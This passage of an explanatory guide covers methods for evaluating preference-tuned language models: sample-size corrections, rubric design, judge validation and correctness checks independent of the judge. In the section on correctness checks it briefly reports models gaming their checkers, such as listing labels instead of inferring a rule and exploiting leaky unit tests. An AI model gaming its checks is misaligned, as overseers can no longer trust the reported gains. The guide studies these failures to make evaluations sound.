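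Tests with open answers have the same problem, even though guessing rarely succeeds. In *OMEGA*, accuracy on the hardest problems about greatest common divisors was 3% both before and after training. This may mean that the model learned nothing useful for these problems, or that they were too hard to show what it had learned.

Before tuning begins, the evaluator should try a candidate control on the starting model and on a clearly stronger one. The starting model should score roughly midway between chance and the maximum. If the stronger model doesn't score higher, the control is probably not measuring the intended skill.

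*Autorubric* (2026), which describes a software framework for rubric scoring, includes a well-matched control. The training reward came from a judge model's scores for how well responses followed complex instructions. The control was IFEval, a separate set of instructions that a program can check. Scores on eight of the nine instruction types stayed level or improved, by up to 4.5 percentage points. This is encouraging, but the overall change was not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

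### Why paraphrases inflate the sample size

Five wordings of 100 tasks make 500 prompts, but they don't provide 500 independent pieces of evidence. A model that explains magnetism badly under one wording will probably do so under the other four. The standard correction is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965:

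design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

n is the number of prompts, m is now the number of prompts per family, and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always the same). With m = 5 and ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the 500 prompts count as about 119 independent ones.

The corrected standard error is the usual one multiplied by the square root of the design effect. For a win rate of 60% on 500 independent prompts, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. Multiplying by √4.2 gives 4.5 points. This correction can change whether a win rate is distinguishable from 50%. For a win rate of 56%, it widens the 95% interval from about 52% to 60% to about 47% to 65%, which includes 50%.

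Writing more paraphrases barely increases the effective sample size. With 20 wordings per family, there would be 2,000 prompts, but the effective sample size would rise only from 119 to 123, and it can never exceed 100/0.8, or 125. Adding 400 new families with one wording each would increase it far more.

The value of 0.8 is an assumption, and real values vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives figures for MGSM, a test of 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The standard error was 1.62 points when translations of the same question were treated as a group and 0.86 points when they were treated as independent, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error.

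*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the design effect to paraphrase families and warns that it is only a first approximation. The formula is handy for planning. Once the results are in, the evaluator can calculate the standard error directly, as Miller recommends:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over families [ Σ within the family (d − d̄) ]² )

For each prompt, d is the tuned model's score minus the starting model's, and d̄ is the average of d over all prompts. Summing the deviations from d̄ within each family before squaring gives more weight to five wordings that deviate in the same direction than to five whose deviations cancel out.

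This formula needs a fair number of families. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which these standard errors tend to be too small. The groups also have to match the claim. If an evaluator claims that the tuned model is better at new task types, and the test has 100 prompts from each of five types, the sample size for that claim is closer to five than to 500.

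### A development set and a final test

If a developer picks the training checkpoint with the best score on a set of prompts, that score will be too high on average, because the choice favours lucky results as well as good models. For example, if ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of three points, the best score will average about 4.6 points above the true value. The inflation is usually smaller in practice, because real checkpoints resemble one another and answer the same prompts, but it doesn't disappear.

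In *Autorubric*, the best of the checkpoints that the developers monitored scored 0.795 on 81 validation prompts, up from 0.756 at the start. It came from step 25 of 50, in the third of five passes through the data. The training score peaked at the same step, so the improvement is probably real in part, but the 3.9 points include an unknown amount of luck.

The evaluator should therefore divide the test families into a development set and a final test. The development set is used to choose checkpoints, training settings and the wording of rubrics. The evaluator opens the final test only once, after the developer has finalized the model and the evaluator has finalized the judge and the analysis. Both sets should cover the distances that matter to the claim, but with different families. If the developer resumes training because of a poor final result, the final test has become a development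 set, and the next model needs a new final test. A program that generates problems can produce one with little work. With handwritten prompts, it is wise to write a spare set at the start.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, took this kind of precaution with models that another group had trained and released. They generated a new test set by the same procedure as the training data, so that it could not have influenced training or model selection. Such a set can still contain duplicates of training items, so it is still necessary to search for them.

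### What happens as prompts move away from training

Kirk and colleagues examined how RLHF affects a model's performance on new kinds of prompt and the variety of its responses. They compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning in models based on LLaMA 7B, using GPT-4 to judge the outputs against reference answers. For summarization, the models were trained on Reddit posts and tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. RLHF had the higher win rate on both, and the two methods' win rates fell by about the same amount on news. For general instructions, the drops were again similar on a mildly different test set, but RLHF's win rate fell much less on instructions with several steps that build on each other. By 2023 standards, this was good evidence that RLHF's benefits extend beyond its training prompts.

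In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated the move from Reddit to news with newer models and more training methods, including GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's percentage win rates against human-written summaries.

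| Training on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| supervised fine-tuning | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

Compared with the supervised model, DPO added 30.3 points on Reddit posts and 22.0 on news articles, keeping 73% of its gain. GRPO added 3.0 and 22.7. The two models are therefore about equally good on news, and these gains suggest that GRPO's gap in the last column is small because it barely improved on Reddit. Most of DPO's gap was there from the start, since the untrained model already had a gap of 29 points. Karouzos and colleagues interpret the column differently, concluding that DPO specialises too much in the training domain and that GRPO prevents this.

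The case against DPO is stronger in another model, OLMo-3-7B. After supervised fine-tuning on both kinds of text, DPO on Reddit preferences added 46.3 points on Reddit and 26.5 on news, so 57% of the gain carried over to news. After supervised fine-tuning on news alone, DPO added 51.4 points on Reddit and 22.2 on news, so 43% carried over. In both cases, the model had already been fine-tuned on news articles before DPO.

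A small gap can also conceal a lack of transfer. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama on preferences from an engineering forum and tested it on questions from a cooking forum. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO together raised the win rate from 54.6% to 60.7% on engineering questions, but only from 61.4% to 61.5% on cooking questions. The final gap is less than a point, yet hardly any of the gain carried over. Some of the cooking answers also treated cooking as an engineering problem, which the ordinary judge did not penalise. A judge instructed to penalise this gave the tuned model a win rate of 57.6% on cooking.

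Safety training transferred better in OLMo-3-7B. The model was trained on prompts about cybercrime, then scored by the share of its responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. With KTO, a method that learns from responses labelled desirable or undesirable, that share rose by 38.6 points on cybercrime and 28.3 points on violence and physical harm. With DPO and no supervised stage, the share rose by 19.3 and 9.9 points.

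A developer who adds even a little training data from the test domain can no longer treat that domain as new. When Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama with DPO on synthetic preference pairs about news articles, its win rate on news reached 78.5%. Training on only a tenth of those pairs gave a win rate of 77.1%.

These experiments mostly change the domain in one jump, so they can't show how far from the training domain a gain fades. The models are also small, and Karouzos and colleagues note that larger ones may behave differently.

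The evidence on rubric-based training is newer and more mixed. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) compares several rewards for long factual answers. Strict rewards for grounding (keeping to supported facts) produced the best grounding within the training distribution but the worst behaviour outside it. Rewards from a rubric alone had the opposite effect. Only a reward that combined a rubric with a softer grounding term beat the starting model on both measures in both model families.

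In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on science rubrics raised a four-billion-parameter model's score from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared in four answer orders, giving 792 answers. The gain is between about one standard error, if the four orders always gave the same result, and a little over two, if all 792 answers were independent. Comparing the two models question by question would probably give a more precise estimate of the gain.

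*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests ordinary rubric-based training on seven benchmarks outside the training domain. A four-billion-parameter model gained 6.4 points on average and an eight-billion-parameter model gained 6.3. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that uses no rubric, was the only benchmark on which both models scored lower, by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger.

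## Scoring preference with a rubric

The starting model and the tuned model both answer the held-out prompts, and a judge marks their responses against a rubric. The evaluator then has to turn those marks into a number.

### From marks to a score

In the simplest kind of rubric, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion. Good features have positive weights and faults have negative ones. For the prompt "Draft a complaint about a late parcel", a very short rubric might be:

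| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The letter asks for a specific remedy, such as a refund. | +5 |
| The letter gives a date by which the customer expects a reply. | +3 |
| The letter insults the company or its staff. | −4 |

Adding up the weights of the criteria marked "yes" gives a total between −4 and +8. Other prompts have other weights, so the evaluator converts each total to a scale from 0 to 1:

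score = (T − N) / (P − N)

The score is (T − N)/(P − N), where T is the response's total, P is the sum of the positive weights (8) and N is the sum of the negative weights (−4). A polite letter that asks for a refund but gives no date has a T of 5 and scores (5 + 4)/(8 + 4), or 0.75. If the same letter also insults the staff, T drops to 1 and the score drops to 5/12, or 0.42.

Under this formula a blank page scores 4/12, or 0.33, because it incurs no penalties. Another common version divides T by P and sets negative results to zero. The two letters then score 0.63 and 0.13, and the blank page scores 0, but so does a letter containing only insults. Either version is acceptable if the evaluator applies it to both models and states which one.

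Under the first formula, the score of an empty response depends on the size of the penalties. This is another reason to compare the two models' scores on the same prompt rather than scores from different prompts.

The weights are value judgments, and the evaluator should fix them before opening the final test. They also determine how far good features can offset faults. In this rubric, a reply date (+3) nearly cancels an insult (−4). If no good feature should offset a fault, capping the score of any response that has it, or reporting its frequency separately, is better than looking for a large enough penalty.

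### Writing criteria that a judge can apply

"The letter is clear, professional and persuasive" is a poor criterion, because a judge has no right answer for a letter that is clear but unpersuasive. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, check five properties of a criterion:

- It measures one behaviour.
- Its scoring conditions don't contradict each other.
- A judge can check it from the prompt, the response and any material supplied with them.
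- It describes high-scoring and low-scoring responses concretely enough to apply.
- It makes clear when it applies.

"The company will probably give a refund" fails the third test because the letter doesn't show whether it is true. "The letter asks for a specific remedy" passes all five tests.

Rubric writers should work from the prompt alone, because someone who has already seen the responses can easily write criteria that favour one of them. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria per prompt without seeing any response. The criteria could include requirements that the prompt only implies, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their drafts and removed anything subjective or inessential.

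Writing rubrics by hand is slow, and a language model could write them instead. Zhang and colleagues tested this option on 1,147 pairs of responses, each with a human verdict. Each judge chose the better response with no rubric, with a model-written rubric and with the human-written one. For five of the seven judges, the table gives the percentage of human verdicts each one matched.

| Judge | No rubric | Model-written rubric | Human-written rubric |
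|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Human-written rubrics beat model-written ones by 22 to 28 points across all seven judges. Neither generating more model-written rubrics for each prompt nor having the model revise them closed the gap. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, two human-written criteria picked at random gave 75.4% accuracy, compared with 58% for a full model-written rubric.

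One prompt shows how a model-written rubric can go wrong. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to ask for the missing rate. The model-written rubric has a criterion for accurate arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed a 3% rate to one that asked for the rate.

The size of the gap depends on which pairs are used. Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult ones, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. That explains why judges without a rubric did little better than chance, or worse. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

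In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller benefit from rubrics. They had eight judges assess how natural, appropriate and locally accurate responses were in 47 language varieties. Human-written rubrics raised the judges' accuracy in predicting human preferences by about 2.5 points on average when the judge graded one response at a time, and by about one point when it graded two together. These rubrics were five-point guides to qualities such as fluency and tone, not lists of what a particular prompt needs. A rubric probably helps most when it contains a requirement the judge would otherwise miss, although the two benchmarks' pairs also differ in difficulty.

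A general rubric for many prompts takes less work, but it is a weak predictor of preferences. Roy and colleagues extracted such rubrics from 1,000 human preference pairs in each of four collections and tested them on 3,000 other pairs from each. Judges using these rubrics picked the preferred response 65.0% of the time on average. Some criteria, such as brevity, distinguished the responses in many pairs but favoured the preferred one only about half the time. Removing such criteria raised accuracy to only 68.6%. An evaluator can run the same check on the development set, and should state a reason, such as safety, for keeping any criterion that fails.

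For a held-out set of moderate size, people should write the rubrics, or at least correct a model's drafts. One rubric can cover a whole prompt family, so paraphrases need no new rubric unless they change what the response has to do.

Even with human-written rubrics, the best judges matched only about 85% of the verdicts in RubricBench. Some disagreement is unavoidable, but Zhang and colleagues also found judges misapplying the criteria. One judge noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it for its better explanation. Another found that both responses met every criterion, then invented a new one to separate them. The evaluator can prevent both errors by asking the judge only for a yes-or-no mark on each criterion and using a program to add up the marks and record equal totals as ties.

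### Keeping correctness out of the total

Many rubrics include "the answer is correct" as a criterion, but counting it toward a total preference score lets good style make up for wrong answers. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to clear presentation and a correct answer. Tuning raises the share of clear responses from 50% to 90% and lowers the share of correct ones from 70% to 60% (invented figures). The average score rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and a reader who sees only that score cannot tell that the model has become less accurate.

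The correctness score is also only the judge's opinion. The preference rubric should therefore cover only what a reader can see in the response, such as whether it asks for a missing interest rate, and a separate check should establish whether the answer is right.

Correctness can still influence the other marks when the rubric has no criterion for it. A judge may mark down the tone after noticing an error, or overlook an error because they like the tone. The *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), on an open Swiss language model, shows how closely a judge's marks can move together. A judge model graded about 6.2 million responses from 1 to 5 on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It graded each aspect in a separate request, yet the correlations between aspects were between 0.84 and 0.92. Xu and colleagues concluded that the average of the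 four grades was close to a single measure of quality, and they used only the helpfulness grade in a later stage of training.

The separate grades may therefore reflect nearly the same judgment, but the correlations alone don't prove it. The responses came from 24 models of very different sizes, and a very weak model tends to do badly on every aspect. In another dataset, the correlations fell from 0.75–0.85 to 0.64–0.75 when Xu and colleagues removed the effects of prompt and model. The aspects also overlap. The helpfulness rubric includes correctness, and the honesty rubric covers whether the response's confidence matches its correctness, so one factual error can lower three of the four grades.

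Even at a correlation of 0.7, four scores provide only about as much evidence as 1.3 uncorrelated scores, by the design-effect formula 4/(1 + 3 × 0.7). A developer who reports gains in helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following from one judge therefore has closer to one finding than four.

Xu and colleagues also tried each aspect on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs with known preferences. On its hard pairs, which test whether style misleads the judge, the truthfulness grade was higher for the right response 80.4% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the helpfulness grade. On the easy pairs, helpfulness did better, with 88.5% compared with 82.2% for truthfulness. Treating the aspects as interchangeable would hide this difference, which matters here because preference tuning is quite likely to change a model's style.

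An evaluator can test how independently the judge marks each criterion by planting errors. They take a set of correct responses, change one fact or figure in each, and ask the judge to mark both versions. If the altered versions get lower marks for tone and format, those marks partly measure correctness.

### Scoring one response or comparing two

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response and scores it. In pairwise scoring, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and either picks the better one or scores both.

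Pairwise scoring usually separates close responses better than pointwise scoring. Whitehouse and colleagues asked eight judges to grade responses from 1 to 5, first one at a time and then in pairs, and inferred a win, loss or tie from the grades. The judges' accuracy was between 37% and 45% with single responses and between 50% and 59% with pairs. Adding three graded examples to the prompt, a more familiar remedy, changed pointwise accuracy by less than three percentage points.

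Ties account for much of the difference between separate scoring and direct comparison in a larger study. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge 7,000 pairs of responses both ways. When the judge scored each response separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of pairs tied, because it used only about 20 different values. When it compared the responses directly, only 3.9% tied. Agreement with the reference labels rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, counting unresolved ties as half right. Where separate scores tied but the labels favoured one response, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could distinguish many responses that it had scored equally.

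Comparing responses in pairs is not always better than scoring them separately. Landesberg also had judges choose the best of four responses, either by scoring each one or by comparing all six pairs. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26.2% of the possible improvement over a random choice with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. GPT-5 achieved 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they are a reason not to assume that more comparisons lead to a better choice.

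Pairwise scoring suits the central question of whether people prefer the tuned model's response to the starting model's, especially when many responses tie if scored separately. Pointwise scoring gives each response its own score on each criterion, so it suits questions about what changed. It also takes fewer judgments to follow a model through training: six checkpoints need six per prompt, while comparing every pair in both orders needs 30. Pointwise scores also remain usable when another model is added. An evaluator who uses both methods should choose in advance which one will provide the main result.

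### Order, ties and repeated judgments

A judge that favours the first response can create a lead out of nothing. Suppose it picks the first response regardless of quality in a share b of comparisons, and otherwise prefers the tuned model's response with probability q. The tuned model's win rate is then:

- tuned response first: b + (1 − b)q
- tuned response second: (1 − b)q
- average of both orders: b/2 + (1 − b)q

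Suppose a judge picks whichever response is in its favoured position in 20% of comparisons, and prefers the tuned model's response in 70% of the rest (both figures are invented). The tuned model's win rate is then 76% if its response is always in the favoured position, 56% if it never is, and 66% if every pair is judged in both orders. Judging both orders removes the position advantage, but the win rate is still closer to 50% than the true 70% preference, because a fifth of the verdicts contain no information about quality. Randomising the order gives the same win rate on average with half as many judgements, but doesn't show which verdicts depended on the order.

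When the judge picks a different winner in each order, the evaluator should record a tie and report how often this happens. Dropping those pairs would bring the win rate in this example back to 70%. But in practice, the judge is most likely to change its pick when the responses are close, so dropping the pairs would exaggerate the lead.

The judge should also be allowed to declare a tie, since forcing it to choose between equal responses adds noise. Reports should give the number of ties alongside the win rate. If a tie counts as half a win, 10 wins and 90 ties give a win rate of 55%, and so do 55 wins and 45 losses. In the first case the tuned model matches its opponent on most prompts and beats it on the rest, while in the second it is worse on nearly half of them.

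If pointwise scores produce too many ties, finer scores may help. For Apertus, Xu and colleagues averaged the grades from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the judge model gave it. A judge that gives 60% to grade 4 and 40% to grade 5 thus produces a score of 4.4 instead of 4.

Repeating the judgment is another way to break ties. When Landesberg averaged five scores for each response, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%. Accuracy on 500 prompts rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the broken ties did not lead to better choices. Repeating judgments does show how unstable a judge is. Roy and colleagues reran judgments under rubrics from six sources, and the judge changed its winner 13.9% of the time even with the most stable source.

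Repeats cannot replace prompts. With n independent prompts and k judgments of each response, the standard error of the average difference is

SE = √( (σₚ² + σⱼ²/k) / n )

where σₚ is the spread of the true differences between prompts and σⱼ is the spread between repeated judgments of the same difference. Take σₚ as 0.20, σⱼ as 0.10 and n as 200, again as an illustration. One judgment each gives a standard error of 0.016, and five give 0.014. Doubling the number of prompts with one judgment each brings it down to 0.011 for less than half as many judgments.

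### Validating the judge on the evaluator's own prompts

A judge's record on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how well it will do on complaint letters. To test it on them, the evaluator collects pairs of responses from the starting and tuned models on development prompts, and asks at least three people to choose the better response in each pair. These people should not know which model wrote which response, should see the responses in random order, and should be free to declare a tie. The judge then marks the same pairs under the conditions planned for the final test.

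If a judge agrees with people on 75% of 200 pairs from different families, the standard error is about three percentage points, so a few hundred pairs are enough for a useful estimate. The baseline for the judge's agreement rate is how often one person agrees with the others, since no judge can agree with everyone when people disagree.

Overall agreement can hide a bias towards one model. Let a be the judge's agreement rate on pairs where people prefer the tuned response, and c its rate on pairs where they prefer the starting response. If people prefer the tuned response in a share w of pairs, then, leaving ties aside,

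judge's win rate = a × w + (1 − c) × (1 − w)

Suppose a is 85% and c is 65%, which averages to a respectable 75%. If people like the two models equally, w is 50% and the judge still reports a 60% win rate for the tuned model. Solving for w gives a correction:

w = (judge's win rate − (1 − c)) / (a + c − 1)

A reported win rate of 65% would correspond to a human win rate of 60%. The correction is rough, because dividing by a + c − 1 (here 0.5) doubles any error in the numerator. In a real case of such a bias, Whitehouse and colleagues trained a model against one of their judges, and language-model evaluators then rated its improvement 0.6 points higher than human raters did.

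Agreement between judge models cannot replace human labels. Roy and colleagues compared six rubric sources, and the one that produced the most agreement between judges was not the best predictor of human preferences.

Many evaluators report the correlation between the judge's scores and reference scores over all responses to all prompts, which can be high even when the judge misranks responses to the same prompt. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt have reference scores of 0.9 and 0.8, two responses to a hard prompt have 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge gives them 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation is 0.95 because the judge gives higher scores to responses to the easy prompt, but on both prompts it scores the worse response higher.

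Landesberg measured this effect by recalculating the correlation after subtracting each prompt's average from its scores. The last column below gives the recovery, which is the judge's improvement over a random choice as a percentage of the improvement a perfect choice would achieve.

| Test | Prompts | Correlation, all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 21.0% |
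| Main study with a deliberately bad response added | 5,000 | 0.82 | not given | 67.2% |
| Pilot with four responses from one model | 24 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 2.2% |
| Mathematics with known answers | 512 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 30% |

In the main study, GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt. It gave equal scores to 66.5% of response pairs and identified the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The pilot has the widest gap between the two correlations, but 24 prompts are too few to estimate its size precisely. The reference scores, which came with the dataset in the main study and from a stronger language model in the pilot, are also imperfect.

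Stronger judges can do much better. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.87 over all responses and 0.70 within prompts, and its recovery was 69.4%. All five judges in that comparison had a lower correlation within prompts than overall.

Landesberg points out that overall agreement can be good enough for ranking whole models, and averaging over hundreds of prompts does remove much of the noise that would affect a single choice. But the tuned and starting models answer the same prompts, so a judge's ability to tell easy prompts from hard ones doesn't help compare them. Only its ability to tell apart two responses to the same prompt can reveal a gain, so the validation should measure that directly. The response pairs should come from the two models under test, because adding obviously bad responses makes a judge look better than it will be in use.

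Each mathematics problem came with 32 candidate solutions already marked right or wrong. Choosing a solution by the judge's scores achieved less than a third of the possible improvement over choosing one at random.

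## Adding a correctness check that does not depend on the judge

Landesberg could measure the judge's mistakes on those mathematics problems only because the problems had known answers. An evaluator who compares a tuned model with its starting model likewise needs a way to establish which responses are correct, in addition to the judge's scores. Those scores should not affect the result of the correctness check.

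### Four conditions for independence

A correctness check is independent of the judge when it meets four conditions:

- It draws on evidence other than a judge's opinion, such as a known answer, a program's output or a source document. A second judge model that reads a response and calls it correct doesn't qualify, however strong it is.
- It ignores style. For 17 × 24, a bare "408" passes and a neatly worked 398 fails.
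- It played no part in the training signal. A model rewarded for passing two simple unit tests, as in an RLHF study described in the next section, needs different tests for its evaluation. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, include an experiment in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points while held-out accuracy changed by only 0.20.
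- The evaluator fixed it before seeing any results. Someone who loosens the rounding rule after noticing that the tuned model narrowly missed several answers has chosen the check to suit the result.

### What each kind of check misses

For a question with one short answer, a program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the known one, allowing for rounding in numbers. A response can pass even if its reasoning is unsound. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where models are supposed to infer a general rule, but the checker tests only the labels they predict. After training against such a checker, one model listed labels on up to 74% of the hard tasks instead of finding the rule.

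Programs of this kind also reject correct answers that come in an unexpected form. One problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) has the answer 448/15625. The model gave 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but the checker marked it wrong. Across 500 mathematics problems, that checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. A language model used as the checker wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168, so replacing the program with a model can increase both kinds of error.

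The subject of a question also affects how often rule-based programs accept correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, they accept on average 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science. *General-Reasoner* (2025) found wrongful rejections most common when the answer was a list or free text. An evaluator who writes new questions can avoid many of these rejections by asking for a single number in a stated unit.

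Unit tests run a program the model wrote and compare its output with the expected output. The tests should be hidden from the model, which could otherwise write code that handles only the tested cases. Tests miss any fault they don't exercise. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to 26 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and found that 92 of the 584 repairs that had passed were wrong. Extra tests can also reject correct programs. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, the original tests had accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended test suite rejected, and only about half of those were wrong on inspection.

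Formal proof checkers offer the strongest but narrowest guarantee. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a small program called the kernel verifies every step. The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that somebody translated the original problem into that statement correctly. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) shows how the translation goes wrong. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula that is correct in ordinary arithmetic can mean something different in Lean. In one problem, the translated assumptions contradicted each other, which made any conclusion trivially provable.

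An automatic search of five Lean benchmarks and their variants produced 4,833 warnings, including 398 with mechanical proof of a fault. The same problem can appear in several variants, so these counts don't give an error rate, but they show that someone who understands the mathematics needs to compare each formal statement with the original problem before the test begins.

Constraint checks test whether a response obeys instructions about its form, such as a word limit or a required heading. IFEval, mentioned earlier as a control test, works this way. These checks are easy to run and reliable, but they don't test whether the content is correct. For example, a complaint letter can pass checks for a 150-word limit and the word "refund" even if it is addressed to the wrong company. If the training rubric rewarded the same constraints, the check is also not independent of training.

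For factual writing, the evaluator can compare each claim with a source chosen in advance. This method misses errors in the source, and true claims that the source doesn't cover will look unsupported. It also misses omissions unless the evaluator lists beforehand the facts that a good answer must contain. Deciding whether the source supports a claim still requires judgment. For a large set, a language model can make these decisions if it sees only the claim and the relevant passage, and if people check a sample of its decisions.

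Where no program or document can settle whether a response is correct, the remaining option is to ask experts who don't know which model wrote it. They should work out their own answer or consult the evidence before reading the response, because an expert who only gives an impression of it is acting as another judge. Experts also need enough time to run the code or follow the proof, since a quick reader is more likely to trust a confident tone. Even careful experts miss faults, as the history of SWE-bench Verified, described below, shows.

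### When most prompts are open-ended

A request to draft a complaint about a late parcel has no single right answer, but the evaluator can add a matched prompt that calls for the same kind of writing and includes a question with a known answer. Suppose that in this prompt an £85 order due on 3 March arrived on 17 March, and under the seller's terms the customer is owed 2% of the price for each day's delay, up to 20%. The customer wants a letter that claims the correct amount. Fourteen days at 2% is 28%, which is over the limit, so the letter should claim 20%, or £17. The judge can score the letter as usual while a program checks it for that amount.

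Matched prompts should resemble the open-ended ones in subject, length and difficulty. Adding a hundred school arithmetic questions to a test of complaint letters would not measure whether the facts in the letters are correct.

Long responses often contain claims that the evaluator can check, even when the prompt has no single right answer. Both the number and the proportion of wrong claims matter. Suppose the starting model makes five checkable claims and gets four right, while the tuned model makes ten and gets eight right. Both are 80% accurate, but the tuned model's response contains two errors instead of one. A model can also raise its accuracy by making fewer claims, so a list of required facts is useful here too.

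The results should include the share of prompts that the check covers. Suppose it covers 120 of 400 prompts, or 30%, and accuracy on those rises by six points. That adds 1.8 points to accuracy over the whole set, and a fall of only 2.6 points on the other 280 prompts would cancel it. The covered prompts are rarely a random sample, because questions with checkable answers tend to come from mathematics, programming and factual recall. A gain on them is therefore evidence about those prompts and, at most, others much like them.

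### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Evaluators who lack prompts with known answers can start from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a public collection described in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). Its correctness part has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and every response is labeled right or wrong. The prompts come from five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (difficult science questions), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval. The labels come from each benchmark's own program or answer key, so they don't depend on a judge.

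All 32 responses to a prompt come from the same model, one of four in use in 2024. Frick and colleagues dropped prompts that the model always or never got right and, with some exceptions, those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct responses. A judge therefore has to tell correct responses from incorrect ones that may look much like them, a task similar to comparing a tuned model with its starting model.

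To test judges, Frick and colleagues drew pairs with one right and one wrong response and counted how often each judge preferred the right one. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows four of their results as percentages. Athene and Nemotron are reward models, and the last row is a simple baseline that, as its name suggests, chooses by response length.

| Judge | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval |
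|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 |
| Claude 3.5 (Arena-Hard prompt) | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70 | 65 | 57 | 49 | 63 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 48 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 52 |

Claude 3.5 was the best of these judges on mathematics but barely better than guessing on programs, so a judge's accuracy in one subject is a poor guide to its accuracy in another. Current judges should do better, but an evaluator can run the same test on any judge in an afternoon and report the results by subject.

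Frick and colleagues also used nine reward models to tune copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by DPO, then collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the resulting models without knowing which was which. A reward model's accuracy on human preferences predicted those votes better than its ability to pick correct answers did. This is unsurprising because the votes measured preference, but it is another reason to keep the two scores separate.

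An evaluator who uses PPE to test the tuned model itself has to search the training data for its prompts, because they are public and come from well-known benchmarks. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is a real possibility. The prompts were drawn separately for each of the four models, so the same question can occur more than once, and its copies belong in one family. The stored responses are useful only for testing judges, so the evaluator also has to collect new responses from both models being compared.

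### Errors in well-known tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each taken from a resolved issue in an open-source Python project. The model sees the issue description and edits the code, and its edit counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test. Software engineers vetted the set in 2024, with three of them reviewing each of 1,699 candidate problems.

In February 2026, OpenAI published a new audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that weren't in the description. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix with a different function name failed.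 In another 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond the description. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

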